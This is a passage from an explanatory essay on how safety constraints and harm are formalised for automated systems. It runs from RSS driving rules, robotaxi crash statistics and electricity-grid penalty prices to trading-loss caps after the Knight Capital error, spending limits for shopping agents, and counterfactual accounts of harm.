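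Developers are more interested in a third claim, that a car which follows the rules will never cause a crash, whatever other people do. This is true largely by definition, because under RSS a driver is responsible for a collision only if the driver failed to make the proper response. Whether a court or an injured person would agree depends on whether they define fault the same way.

RSS solves a problem for systems with many agents by dividing a ban on collisions, which is a coupled constraint, into separate duties for each car. An automated car calculates the highest acceleration it may use with respect to each neighbour and stays within the lowest of these limits, so it never has to plan for all its neighbours jointly. This works only because the duties are compatible. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached from behind, a car between two others might have to brake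 and accelerate at the same time.

### A pedestrian, a cut-in and a wet road

Suppose the car is approaching a crossing at 15 m/s with a green light, and a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. A car that responds in 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 21.6 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. Under RSS, the car is not responsible, because it had priority and was entitled to assume that the pedestrian would wait. If the pedestrian had stepped out far enough ahead for the car to stop, the car would have had to stop despite its priority.

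The rules also take no account of how hard the car hits. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² would hit the pedestrian at 5 m/s, while one that brakes at 4 m/s² would hit at about 11 m/s. RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre only if it would avoid the collision altogether, so it does not require the car to brake harder just to reduce the impact speed.

On a residential street, pedestrians have priority and the car has to be more careful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate a circle of 50 centimetres for someone standing in the road, which the car must be able to stay out of. But they let the car assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not dart out. Cars would otherwise have to crawl past every parked vehicle, but the child bears the risk that the assumption is wrong.

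A cut-in raises a similar issue. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are safe as long as there is enough sideways distance between them. If one drifts towards the other, it must stop moving sideways. If a car keeps drifting towards an automated car, the automated car must brake or swerve, provided that this does not endanger anyone else. A car with traffic on all sides may be unable to do either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this because a car can avoid ever being surrounded only by staying off the road.

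Sometimes nobody in a collision is responsible for it. This can happen when an automated car is following another at a safe distance and the front car swerves, revealing a stationary vehicle. The automated car was entitled to assume that the front car was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. If it can neither stop nor change lanes, it hits the stationary vehicle, while the front driver, who broke the rules by getting too close, isn't in the collision. To be safe in such cases at 30 m/s, even with braking of 10 m/s², the automated car would have to stay about 45 metres behind the car in front, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider impractical on a busy motorway.

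On a wet road, a car may be unable to brake as hard as its following distance assumes. Suppose it can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road and therefore follows at 16.5 metres. Rain reduces its braking to 4 m/s², but the car in front has better tyres and can still brake at 8 m/s². The safe gap is now 27.8 metres. If the rear car's software still assumes dry-road braking and the front car brakes hard, the rear car could hit it at 9.5 m/s. RSS allows different parameters for rain, ice and snow, so the formula can handle this case if the software has the correct value for the car's grip. Otherwise, the car can keep the distance its software calculates and still cause the crash.

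### Limits on manoeuvres

Distance limits do not prevent many kinds of bad driving, such as constant lane changes. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, trained a program to choose lane changes under constraints on safety, keeping right and comfort. Their examples include a limit of fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds and a ban on changing lanes unless the car would gain more than 0.25 m/s in the next ten seconds.

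The researchers built the limits into the learning process because blocking unsafe actions afterwards can produce poor results. In one of their examples, an unsafe route is worth 3 points and two safe routes are worth 2 and 1. A program that learns without the limit heads for the 3-point route, and by the time a filter blocks the unsafe step, only the 1-point route is still available. A program that learns with the limit chooses the 2-point route from the start. The researchers trained their driving program in a simulator and on 147 hours of recordings from German motorways, so the work does not show how such limits perform on a public road.

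### Statistical targets and the UN rules

A regulator can instead limit how often vehicles crash, without specifying how they should drive. This is an expected-cost constraint in which each crash counts as a cost and the threshold is a rate per mile or per hour. A fleet can meet this limit and still have crashes that were its own fault, which RSS forbids, but the rate also includes crashes that would be someone else's fault under RSS.

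Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that an accident rate is very hard to verify in advance. They put the risk of a fatal crash at about one per million hours of human driving, or 30 million miles at 30 mph. They prove that a car with a small probability $p$ of an accident per hour has at least a 13.5% chance of completing $1/p$ hours without one. When $p$ is small, the chance is about 37%, so it takes about 90 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that a car is as safe as a human driver. They think society will demand a risk a thousand times lower, which would take at least 30 billion miles to test. They also argue that any change to the driving software would require repeating the test.

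The United Nations' standard nevertheless compares automated vehicles with human drivers. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bennett Jones, identifies the rules as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. A system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and may not rely on software that modifies itself as it drives.

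The manufacturer has to demonstrate this through a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads. It also needs an audited safety management system and has to monitor and report how its vehicles perform in service. The rules don't take effect everywhere automatically. Canada, for example, has to write them into its own regulations first, according to Bennett Jones.

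How safe an automated vehicle must be depends heavily on which human driver it is compared with. Crash statistics describe the average driver, including people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. If a careful driver crashed a third as often as the average one, a robotaxi with two-thirds fewer crashes than average would only just meet the UN standard. Regulators who want to use crash rates as evidence therefore need an estimate of how often careful drivers crash, which ordinary crash records do not provide.

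### Robotaxi crash rates

The most recent independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. It excludes motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

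The main difficulty was counting the same kinds of crashes for automated cars and human drivers. American operators had to report even trivial contacts to the federal road safety regulator, whereas human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read the operators' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. Of 736 crashes involving automated cars from all companies, they judged 159 to be definitely or possibly reportable, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

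This gives Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed for such a calculation. In the table, a ratio below 1 means Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Hit another car from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
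| Was hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Caused a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

The overall reduction is too large to be due to chance, but the figures for pedestrians and cyclists could mean that Waymo does better or worse than human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of about 67%, so the mix of cities explains very little of it. The mix of roads might explain more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with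 8% of human drivers' crashes, but nobody has published the mileage by type of road.

The study can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

Earlier studies found reductions of a similar size or larger. Waymo's researchers reported 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo had driven 170.7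 million miles without a driver by December 2025, so the IIHS figures cover less than a third of that distance.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that automated cars and human drivers have, rather than how many, so it doesn't need mileage data. Jang used a language model to classify operators' reports from all companies, and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

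Both studies suggest that driverless cars rarely run into the vehicle in front, which is the crash a following-distance rule is meant to prevent. Neither shows that RSS or any other particular rule is the reason. Jang also found that operators' wording can affect the classification. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model identified only 7 of them from the operators' descriptions. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the points of contact.

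### Harms outside the crash rate

A crash rate covers only some of the harm a fleet can do. Teoh and colleagues excluded incidents in car parks and other private places, and set aside the 78% of remaining crashes that they considered too minor to report. A robotaxi that blocks a street or delays an ambulance does not raise the rate unless it also hits something.

The overall rate also gives every crash the same weight. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a collision in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. A rate like this would count that collision the same as one that only dented a bumper.

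Injury rates avoid this problem, but they are lower for driverless cars partly because some of those cars have nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang calculates that 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human-driven ones, and that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference. When the driverless car had someone in it, 44% of crashes caused an injury.

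Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it could shrink or disappear if robotaxis add to traffic. A rate per mile doesn't reflect the extra miles, including those that empty cars drive between passengers. At the rates in the IIHS study, robotaxis would cause more total crashes than the human drivers they replaced if they drove more than 3.2 times as many miles.

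## Economic cost as an objective, a price or a cap

Economic cost is loss measured in money, including delay and damage once somebody has put a price on them. A city cannot judge from crash counts alone whether more robotaxi trips are worth more collisions, but it can compare the two if both are priced in money. Economic cost can be an objective for a system to minimise, a price the system pays for each unit by which it exceeds some other limit, or a cap on spending or losses.

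### The shadow price of a delay

Suppose a company rents delivery robots for $50 a day each and can rent one for part of a day. With *n* robots, deliveries arrive 600/*n* minutes late on average. The company wants the cheapest fleet that keeps the average delay within a limit *D* of 20 minutes, so it rents 30 robots for $1,500 a day.

The Lagrangian combines the cost and the limit in one expression, using a multiplier λ that charges for each minute of delay above *D*:

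$$L(n,\lambda) = 50n + \lambda\left(\frac{600}{n} - D\right)$$

At the cheapest fleet that meets the limit, a small change in *n* leaves *L* unchanged, so the derivative is zero:

$$50 - \frac{600\lambda}{n^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{n^2}{12} = 75 \ \text{ when } n = 30$$

This multiplier is the shadow price of the delay limit, in dollars a day per minute. Calculating it directly gives the same answer, because the cheapest fleet costs 30,000/*D* dollars a day, and at 20 minutes that cost falls at a rate of $75 for each extra minute allowed. The rate is exact only for tiny changes. Loosening the limit to 21 minutes saves $71 a day, while tightening it to 19 adds $79 a day. If the company had already committed to 40 robots, the average delay would be 15 minutes and the shadow price would be zero, since moving the limit slightly would not change the cost.

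On an ordinary day, the company could also arrive at 30 robots by charging itself $75 for each minute of average delay, or by minimising delay within a budget of $1,500. The three instructions lead to different numbers of robots when conditions change. The table shows what happens if a holiday rush raises the average delay to 900/*n* minutes.

| Instruction | Robots | Average delay | Daily rental |
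|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise rental, with a delay of at most 20 minutes | 45 | 20 min | $2,250 |
| Minimise rental plus $75 per minute of delay | 36.7 | 24.5 min | $1,837 |
| Minimise delay, with rental of at most $1,500 | 30 | 30 min | $1,500 |

The company pays the full cost of the rush under the delay limit, while its customers wait longer under the budget. The price splits the burden between them but doesn't guarantee customers any particular delay. To keep the delay at 20 minutes, the company would have had to know about the rush and raise the price to $112.50. Some training methods search for the right multiplier automatically, but a price that a company or regulator publishes in advance stays fixed until somebody changes it.

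### A price for reducing the risk of death

American road policy has an official price for preventing deaths. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page updated since, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Despite its name, the figure is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and is not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

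People rarely make such payments openly, so economists infer them, mostly from wages. They compare jobs that are similar except for the risk of a fatal accident and estimate the extra pay workers receive for the added danger. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the figure at $9.1 million for a base year of 2012. Since then the department has adjusted it only for prices and real incomes, so the 56% increase reflects no new evidence about how people weigh money against danger.

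Analysts use the figure of $14.2 million per death prevented to compare the costs and benefits of regulations and public investments. A braking rule that costs $100 million a year and prevents ten deaths has a benefit of $142 million, which exceeds its cost. If it prevents only five deaths, the benefit is $71 million, and the rule fails the test unless it also prevents enough injuries or damage to cover the remaining $29 million. The calculation guides the government's choice of rules but does not require a robotaxi company to pay $14.2 million when one of its cars kills somebody.

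The U.S. Department of Transportation also publishes values for travel time, so an analyst can weigh delay against deaths. At an assumed $20 an hour, one statistical life is worth as much as 710,000 hours of travel time, or one minute on each of 42.6 million trips. A lower speed limit for a robotaxi fleet that prevented one death would pass a cost-benefit test if it added less than 710,000 hours of delay and had no other costs.

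The price also depends on which agency sets it. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A cot safety rule could therefore pass the commission's test in 2025 and fail it a year later on the same evidence.

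### A price for overloading a power line

Electricity markets already put prices on broken limits. Power station owners offer electricity at prices they choose, and a dispatch program calculates how much each station should produce to minimise total cost while keeping the flow on each power line within a limit. These limits are coupled constraints, because the flow on one line depends on the output of many stations.

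The grid operator for most of Texas publishes its prices in ERCOT's *Methodology for Setting Maximum Shadow Prices for Network and Power Balance Constraints* (2025). There, the shadow price of a line limit is the increase in the total cost of dispatch when the limit falls by one megawatt (MW). ERCOT caps this shadow price. Once relieving a line would cost more than the cap, the program lets the flow exceed the limit. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approves both the method and the values:

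- $5,251 per MW for a line that is overloaded now, or for a voltage violation.
- $4,500 per MW for a line above 200 kilovolts that would be overloaded if another part of the network failed.
- $3,500 per MW for such a line between 100 and 200 kilovolts.
- $2,800 per MW for such a line below 100 kilovolts.

Suppose a line is 1 MW over its limit, and the only way to fix this is to shift output from one station to another. Each megawatt shifted takes 0.02 MW off the line, so the program has to shift 50 MW. If the second station charges $105 per megawatt-hour more than the first, the switch costs $5,250 an hour, which is just below the highest cap, so the program makes the switch. If the difference is $150, the switch would cost $7,500 an hour, which is above the cap, so the program leaves the line over its limit.

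A higher cap would protect the line better but would also raise electricity prices. ERCOT calculates that, for two stations placed like these, the cap would have to be $100,000 per megawatt before the program would use power offered at $2,000 per megawatt-hour. If the line stayed overloaded anyway, prices at some locations could rise by $50,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $2,626 under the existing cap.

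When the program fails to relieve a line, human operators take over. They can reroute power, start additional stations, override the dispatch limits of individual stations or plan to cut off some customers. If the program fails repeatedly, for example for more than 20 hours in 30 days, ERCOT recalculates the cap for that line. The new cap can be as low as $2,000 but never above the standard value. A lower cap makes sense when no station can relieve the line at a reasonable cost, because customers would otherwise pay a high price that does not protect the line.

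The charge applies only to the excess over the limit, so the limit holds exactly whenever relief costs less than the cap. The program also always produces an answer, even when no combination of power stations can satisfy every constraint.

Grid operators differ in how they choose the penalty for violating a constraint. PJM, which operates a grid in the eastern United States, sets a default penalty of $2,000 per megawatt-hour in real time and $30,000 in the program that schedules the next day's output, regardless of the line's voltage, according to the *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors* part of its tariff. A notice from PJM (2026) reduced the day-ahead penalty to $2,000 for six constraints because those constraints made it difficult to reach a valid solution. *Risk based penalty price determination procedure for transmission* criticises uniform penalties and proposes higher ones for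 lines whose overload would put the network at greater risk. Ontario's operator derives its penalties from past offers by market participants, according to IESO's *Update on Constraint Violation Pricing*.

Australia's electricity market operator, AEMO, uses penalties mainly to decide which limit to break first. Its *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) sets each penalty as a multiple of the highest price the market allows. That price is A$23,200 per megawatt-hour from July 2026, according to the AEMC, the country's energy rule-maker. A September 2025 update to the schedule, reprinted in McArdle's *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (2025), lists no new values for line limits.

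| What the program gives up | Multiple of the price cap | Penalty per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| A line's thermal safety margin, kept in case something else fails | 30 | A$696,000 |
| Supply to some customers | 150 | A$3.48 million |
| A limit that protects equipment after a failure | 360 | A$8.35 million |

The program therefore uses up a line's safety margin before it cuts off customers, and cuts off customers before it endangers equipment. AEMO needs the A$3.48 million to be larger than some penalties and smaller than others, and the figure is not an estimate of what a blackout costs the people affected.

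Even a ranking of penalties can fail when the penalties add up. AEMO also buys five kinds of reserve that keep the grid's frequency steady when supply falls short, and the penalties for missing all five total 37 per generating unit. It set the penalty for cutting off customers at 150 so that the program would first give up all five reserves at four units, for a total of 148. At a fifth unit the total would reach 185, and the program could cut off customers instead.

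### Should every harm have a price?

The argument for explicit prices is that every binding limit already implies a price, which a company that states only the limit may never notice. If each of the warehouse robots' deliveries earns the company $5, the shadow price of 20 deliveries per collision is $100, which would be indefensible as the price of an injury.

Prices also make it possible to compare safety measures. If a government adopts a rule that costs $50 million for each death it prevents and rejects one that would cost $2 million per death, it could save more lives for the same money by switching. A machine also needs a common scale because its limits can conflict. If a dispatch program treats every constraint as absolute, it has no solution when the constraints can't all be met, and someone has to improvise one.

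Critics object that some losses should not be traded for money. They argue that a price on injuries lets a sufficiently profitable warehouse injure people, even though a worker's claim not to be crushed does not weaken when parcels become more valuable. Defenders of pricing reply that everybody accepts some danger for money or convenience, for example by driving to work. That is true of small risks that people choose for themselves, and the value of a statistical life measures how much people will pay to avoid such risks. But a person who would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death would not usually agree to certain death for $14.2 million, so the figure offers little guidance when a system exposes a few identifiable people to a large risk.

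The person who pays is often not the person harmed. A cost-benefit test compares total gains with total losses, regardless of who bears them, so a fast robot can pass if the company gains more than its workers lose, even if the company doesn't compensate them. Charging the company doesn't necessarily help the people harmed either. A fine on a robotaxi operator, for instance, normally goes to the government. If the operator treats the fine as a business expense, it will keep causing the harm for as long as the extra trips earn more than the fine.

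These objections justify fixed limits for serious harm to people, but prices are adequate for delays, dents and most other losses that money can repair. Under the contact limits, for example, a robot may not press harder on a worker's hand to deliver more parcels. A company or regulator can still calculate and debate the shadow price of such a limit, but the robot cannot exceed the limit by paying that price.

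### Caps on trading losses

Trading programs usually have profit as their objective, so the main economic safeguard is a cap on how much they can put at risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring such caps, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to an exchange or similar trading venue, or that give their customers access.

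The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires each broker to set "appropriate" credit or capital thresholds in advance for each customer and for itself, but it specifies no dollar limit. The broker's systems must reject any order that would take the total over a threshold, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The SEC thus requires a hard constraint, the broker chooses the number, and the broker's software enforces it with a run-time filter.

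The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a trading customer cannot raise its own limit. A broker may, however, use a written contract to assign some legal compliance checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. It may not hand over the financial thresholds, and it remains responsible for the whole system. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

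Firms that are free to choose their own thresholds can choose poor ones. *Market Access*, from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, describes firms that let a trading venue set the capital thresholds for their bond orders, some of which were not sure what their thresholds were. FINRA's 2026 oversight report still found firms with unreasonable thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

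### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of an error in its order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC order that settled the case, describes what happened.

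Knight was preparing the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. A counter had originally stopped the function from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

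In late July 2012, a technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. When trading opened on 1 August, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which sent order after order without counting the shares it had already traded.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The trades left Knight with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

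Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails with an error message that named Power Peg, but staff did not generally read emails of that type. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

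Knight had a $2 million cap on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Staff had to watch a monitoring screen that did not display limits and lagged when trading was heavy. If the positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for a person to react. An automatic block might have kept the loss small.

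Another control limited each order's price to within 9.5% of the best available price. It did not apply to the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the market opened. Even if it had, it would have checked only each order's price, not how many orders the router was sending.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule. Knight had not linked its capital thresholds to the entry of orders, had no adequate check on orders leaving its router, and had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC also found that after one of Knight's trading desks used test data in live trading in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, the firm fixed that fault without examining whether other systems could send erroneous orders. Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the later error had cost it, without admitting or denying the findings.

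Knight's trading also harmed some other traders. During those 45 minutes, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%. The SEC notes that some other traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. A cap on Knight's positions would have protected the traders who got worse prices too, but only as a side effect. A broker with more capital could set a higher cap, stay within it and move prices just as far.

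### Circuit breakers

Market-wide circuit breakers respond to prices rather than to any one firm's positions. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day, and after 3:25 p.m. smaller falls no longer stop it. The breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

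A circuit breaker can stop a crash that limits on individual firms do not prevent. If a hundred trading programs respond to the same bad news by selling, each can stay within its capital threshold while their combined orders cause a crash. Exchanges can halt trading without first finding out who is responsible. But a halt also stops people who had nothing to do with the fall and may urgently need to sell, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins.

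A market-wide circuit breaker would have done little to stop Knight's error. Knight bought some stocks and sold others in similar amounts, so the effects would largely have cancelled out in a broad index. Since 2013, American exchanges have also kept each stock's price within a band around its recent average. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. The band can slow a faulty program, but the firm still needs its own cap to limit how many shares the program buys at prices within the band.

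### Spending limits for software agents

Software agents that shop on a person's behalf also need caps, and payment companies have begun to build them into payments. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. When a buyer confirms a purchase, the payment processor receives the buyer's payment details with a maximum amount, a named merchant and an expiry time, and issues a token valid only within those limits. An agent that misreads a price or is deceived by a seller cannot use the token to pay more than the maximum or to pay anyone else.

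Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from September 2025, covers purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. The user signs an "intent mandate", a digital record of what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a price limit or a deadline. The agent can then buy without asking again, and the mandate is evidence of what the user authorised if there is a dispute. In both protocols, the person whose money is at risk sets the cap. The rule for brokers assigns that decision differently because a broker's mistakes can also hurt its customers and the rest of the market.

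A limit on each purchase does not limit total spending. Under a $200 limit per purchase, ten agents can spend $2,000 by making one purchase each, so a user who wants to spend no more than $500 in total needs a shared budget that every agent draws on. The system also has to reserve the money before each agent pays. Otherwise two agents could both see the same $200 remaining and both spend it.

Even a shared budget would not catch every mistake. Suppose a user asks two agents to plan a trip on a $500 budget, and each books a $180 hotel room for the same night. Both purchases are within the agents' individual limits and the $360 total is within the budget, but the user has paid for a room that nobody needs. A spending cap misses this because it checks only the amount, whereas Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block orders that appear to be duplicates.

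## What harm is and what a cost function leaves out

The user who paid for a second hotel room is $180 worse off, although neither agent broke a limit. To recognise this as harm, we have to compare the user's position with something other than the limit. The most widely held view of harm in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, is that an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

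Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states that an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than they are as a result of the event. That world differs from ours only as much as the event's absence requires. If a robot drops a box on a worker's foot, the closest possible world is one where the box stays on the shelf and the shift goes on as usual.

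*What it means for an event to harm* distinguishes overall harm from "pro tanto" harm, which is harm in some respect. An event can be a pro tanto harm and still leave someone better off overall. For example, a robot that knocks a worker out of the path of a falling shelf may bruise the worker's arm but save their life. A cost function for contact force records the bruise, which is a pro tanto harm, but not the benefit of saving the worker's life.

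### Objections to the comparison

The counterfactual account has trouble with what philosophers call pre-emption, where one cause produces an outcome that a second cause would otherwise have produced. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack made things no worse for him and, on this account, did not harm him. By the same reasoning, a robot that crushes a worker's hand does no harm if another robot was about to crush it.

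The account also implies harm where most people see none. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman only failed to benefit him. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi would harm every pedestrian it did not offer a free ride.

Intuitions about the golf clubs depend on the background. If Batman is a professional golfer who has bought new clubs for Robin, his caddy, at the start of every season, keeping them this year looks more like a harm. The act and its effects are the same, but Robin could reasonably expect to receive the clubs. The baseline for the comparison must therefore come from something other than the facts of cause and effect.

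Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote Bradley's conclusion that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that better-behaved notions should replace. Regulators would find that hard, because the proposal for the EU's AI Act uses "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, by Beckers and colleagues' count.

Hanna defends the account against both pre-emption and failure to benefit. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in a paper also called *Harm*, argues that this defence fails and that both problems have the same source in the account itself. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, attributes the problems to judging every act by the same criterion, and would give priority to the alternatives relevant in the situation. That is plausible for Robin's clubs, but someone still has to decide which alternatives are relevant and, for a machine, must do so in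 advance.

### Two formal accounts

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account into a formula for automated decisions. They compare what the machine did with a default action, which the person asking the question has to specify. In slightly simplified notation, the harm of action $a$ with outcome $y$ is

$$h(a,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U(Y_{\bar a}) - U(y)\}\ \big|\ a, y\big]$$

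Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have produced for the same person in the same circumstances, and $U$ measures how good an outcome is for that person. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a gain in one case from cancelling a loss in another. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, so the calculation needs a causal model as well as data.

Expected benefit has the mirror-image formula, and Richens and colleagues prove that an action's advantage over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A system that maximises utility is therefore indifferent between an action with a benefit of 10 and no harm and one with a benefit of 20 and a harm of 10. To make the system prefer the harmless action, Richens and colleagues subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where a larger $\lambda$ means greater aversion to harm.

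The account by Beckers and colleagues uses a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could expect, instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person ends up below the default utility.
2. For some alternative action, the choice of the actual one caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causes is broader than asking what would have happened otherwise, because it lets the analyst hold some facts fixed at their actual values while changing the action. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Robin's clubs are not a problem either, since his default utility is that of having no new clubs unless he had reason to expect them.

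### One example in both accounts

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Of 1,000 patients, 200 die under either treatment, so a cost function that counts deaths gives both the same cost. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

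The table gives the number of patients harmed per 1,000, assuming that a patient's responses to the disease and to each treatment are independent. For the account by Beckers and colleagues, the default utility is that of a cured patient.

| Action | Deaths | Richens and colleagues, default of no treatment | Richens and colleagues, default of treatment 1 | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
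| No treatment | 500 | 0 | 300 | 460 |
| Treatment 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| Treatment 2 | 200 | 100 | 160 | 200 |

If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 200 people, half of whom would have survived the disease, so it harms 100.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) compare each treatment with every alternative and find that treatment 1 harms 160 people and treatment 2 harms 200. Of the 200 people who die after treatment 1, 160 would have lived with treatment 2. The other 40 would have died whatever the doctor did, so treatment 1 did not harm them. Treatment 2 counts as harming those same 40 because it kills them before the disease can, and this pre-emption accounts for the whole difference between the two totals.

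Each group objects to the other's numbers. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that turns everyone away harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that the default depends on the question. If a doctor's guidelines require treatment 1, that treatment is the default, and withholding it harms 300 people. A passing stranger has no duty of care, so the default is to do nothing. Richens and colleagues also object to the claim that treatment 1 harms anyone, because medicine usually measures a drug's harm against a placebo, not against the best drug for each patient.

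They also give a counterexample to the broader test for causes. An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Holding fixed that the second sharpshooter never fired makes the officer's inaction a cause of the death, and so a harm, even though no rescue could have succeeded. This result is doubtful, although the same step gives the right answer for the heart attack.

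The measured harm from a deployed machine depends more on the default, or baseline for comparison, than on the formula. As with crash rates, the harm a robotaxi company reported would depend on whether it compared its cars with average drivers, careful drivers or its own previous software.

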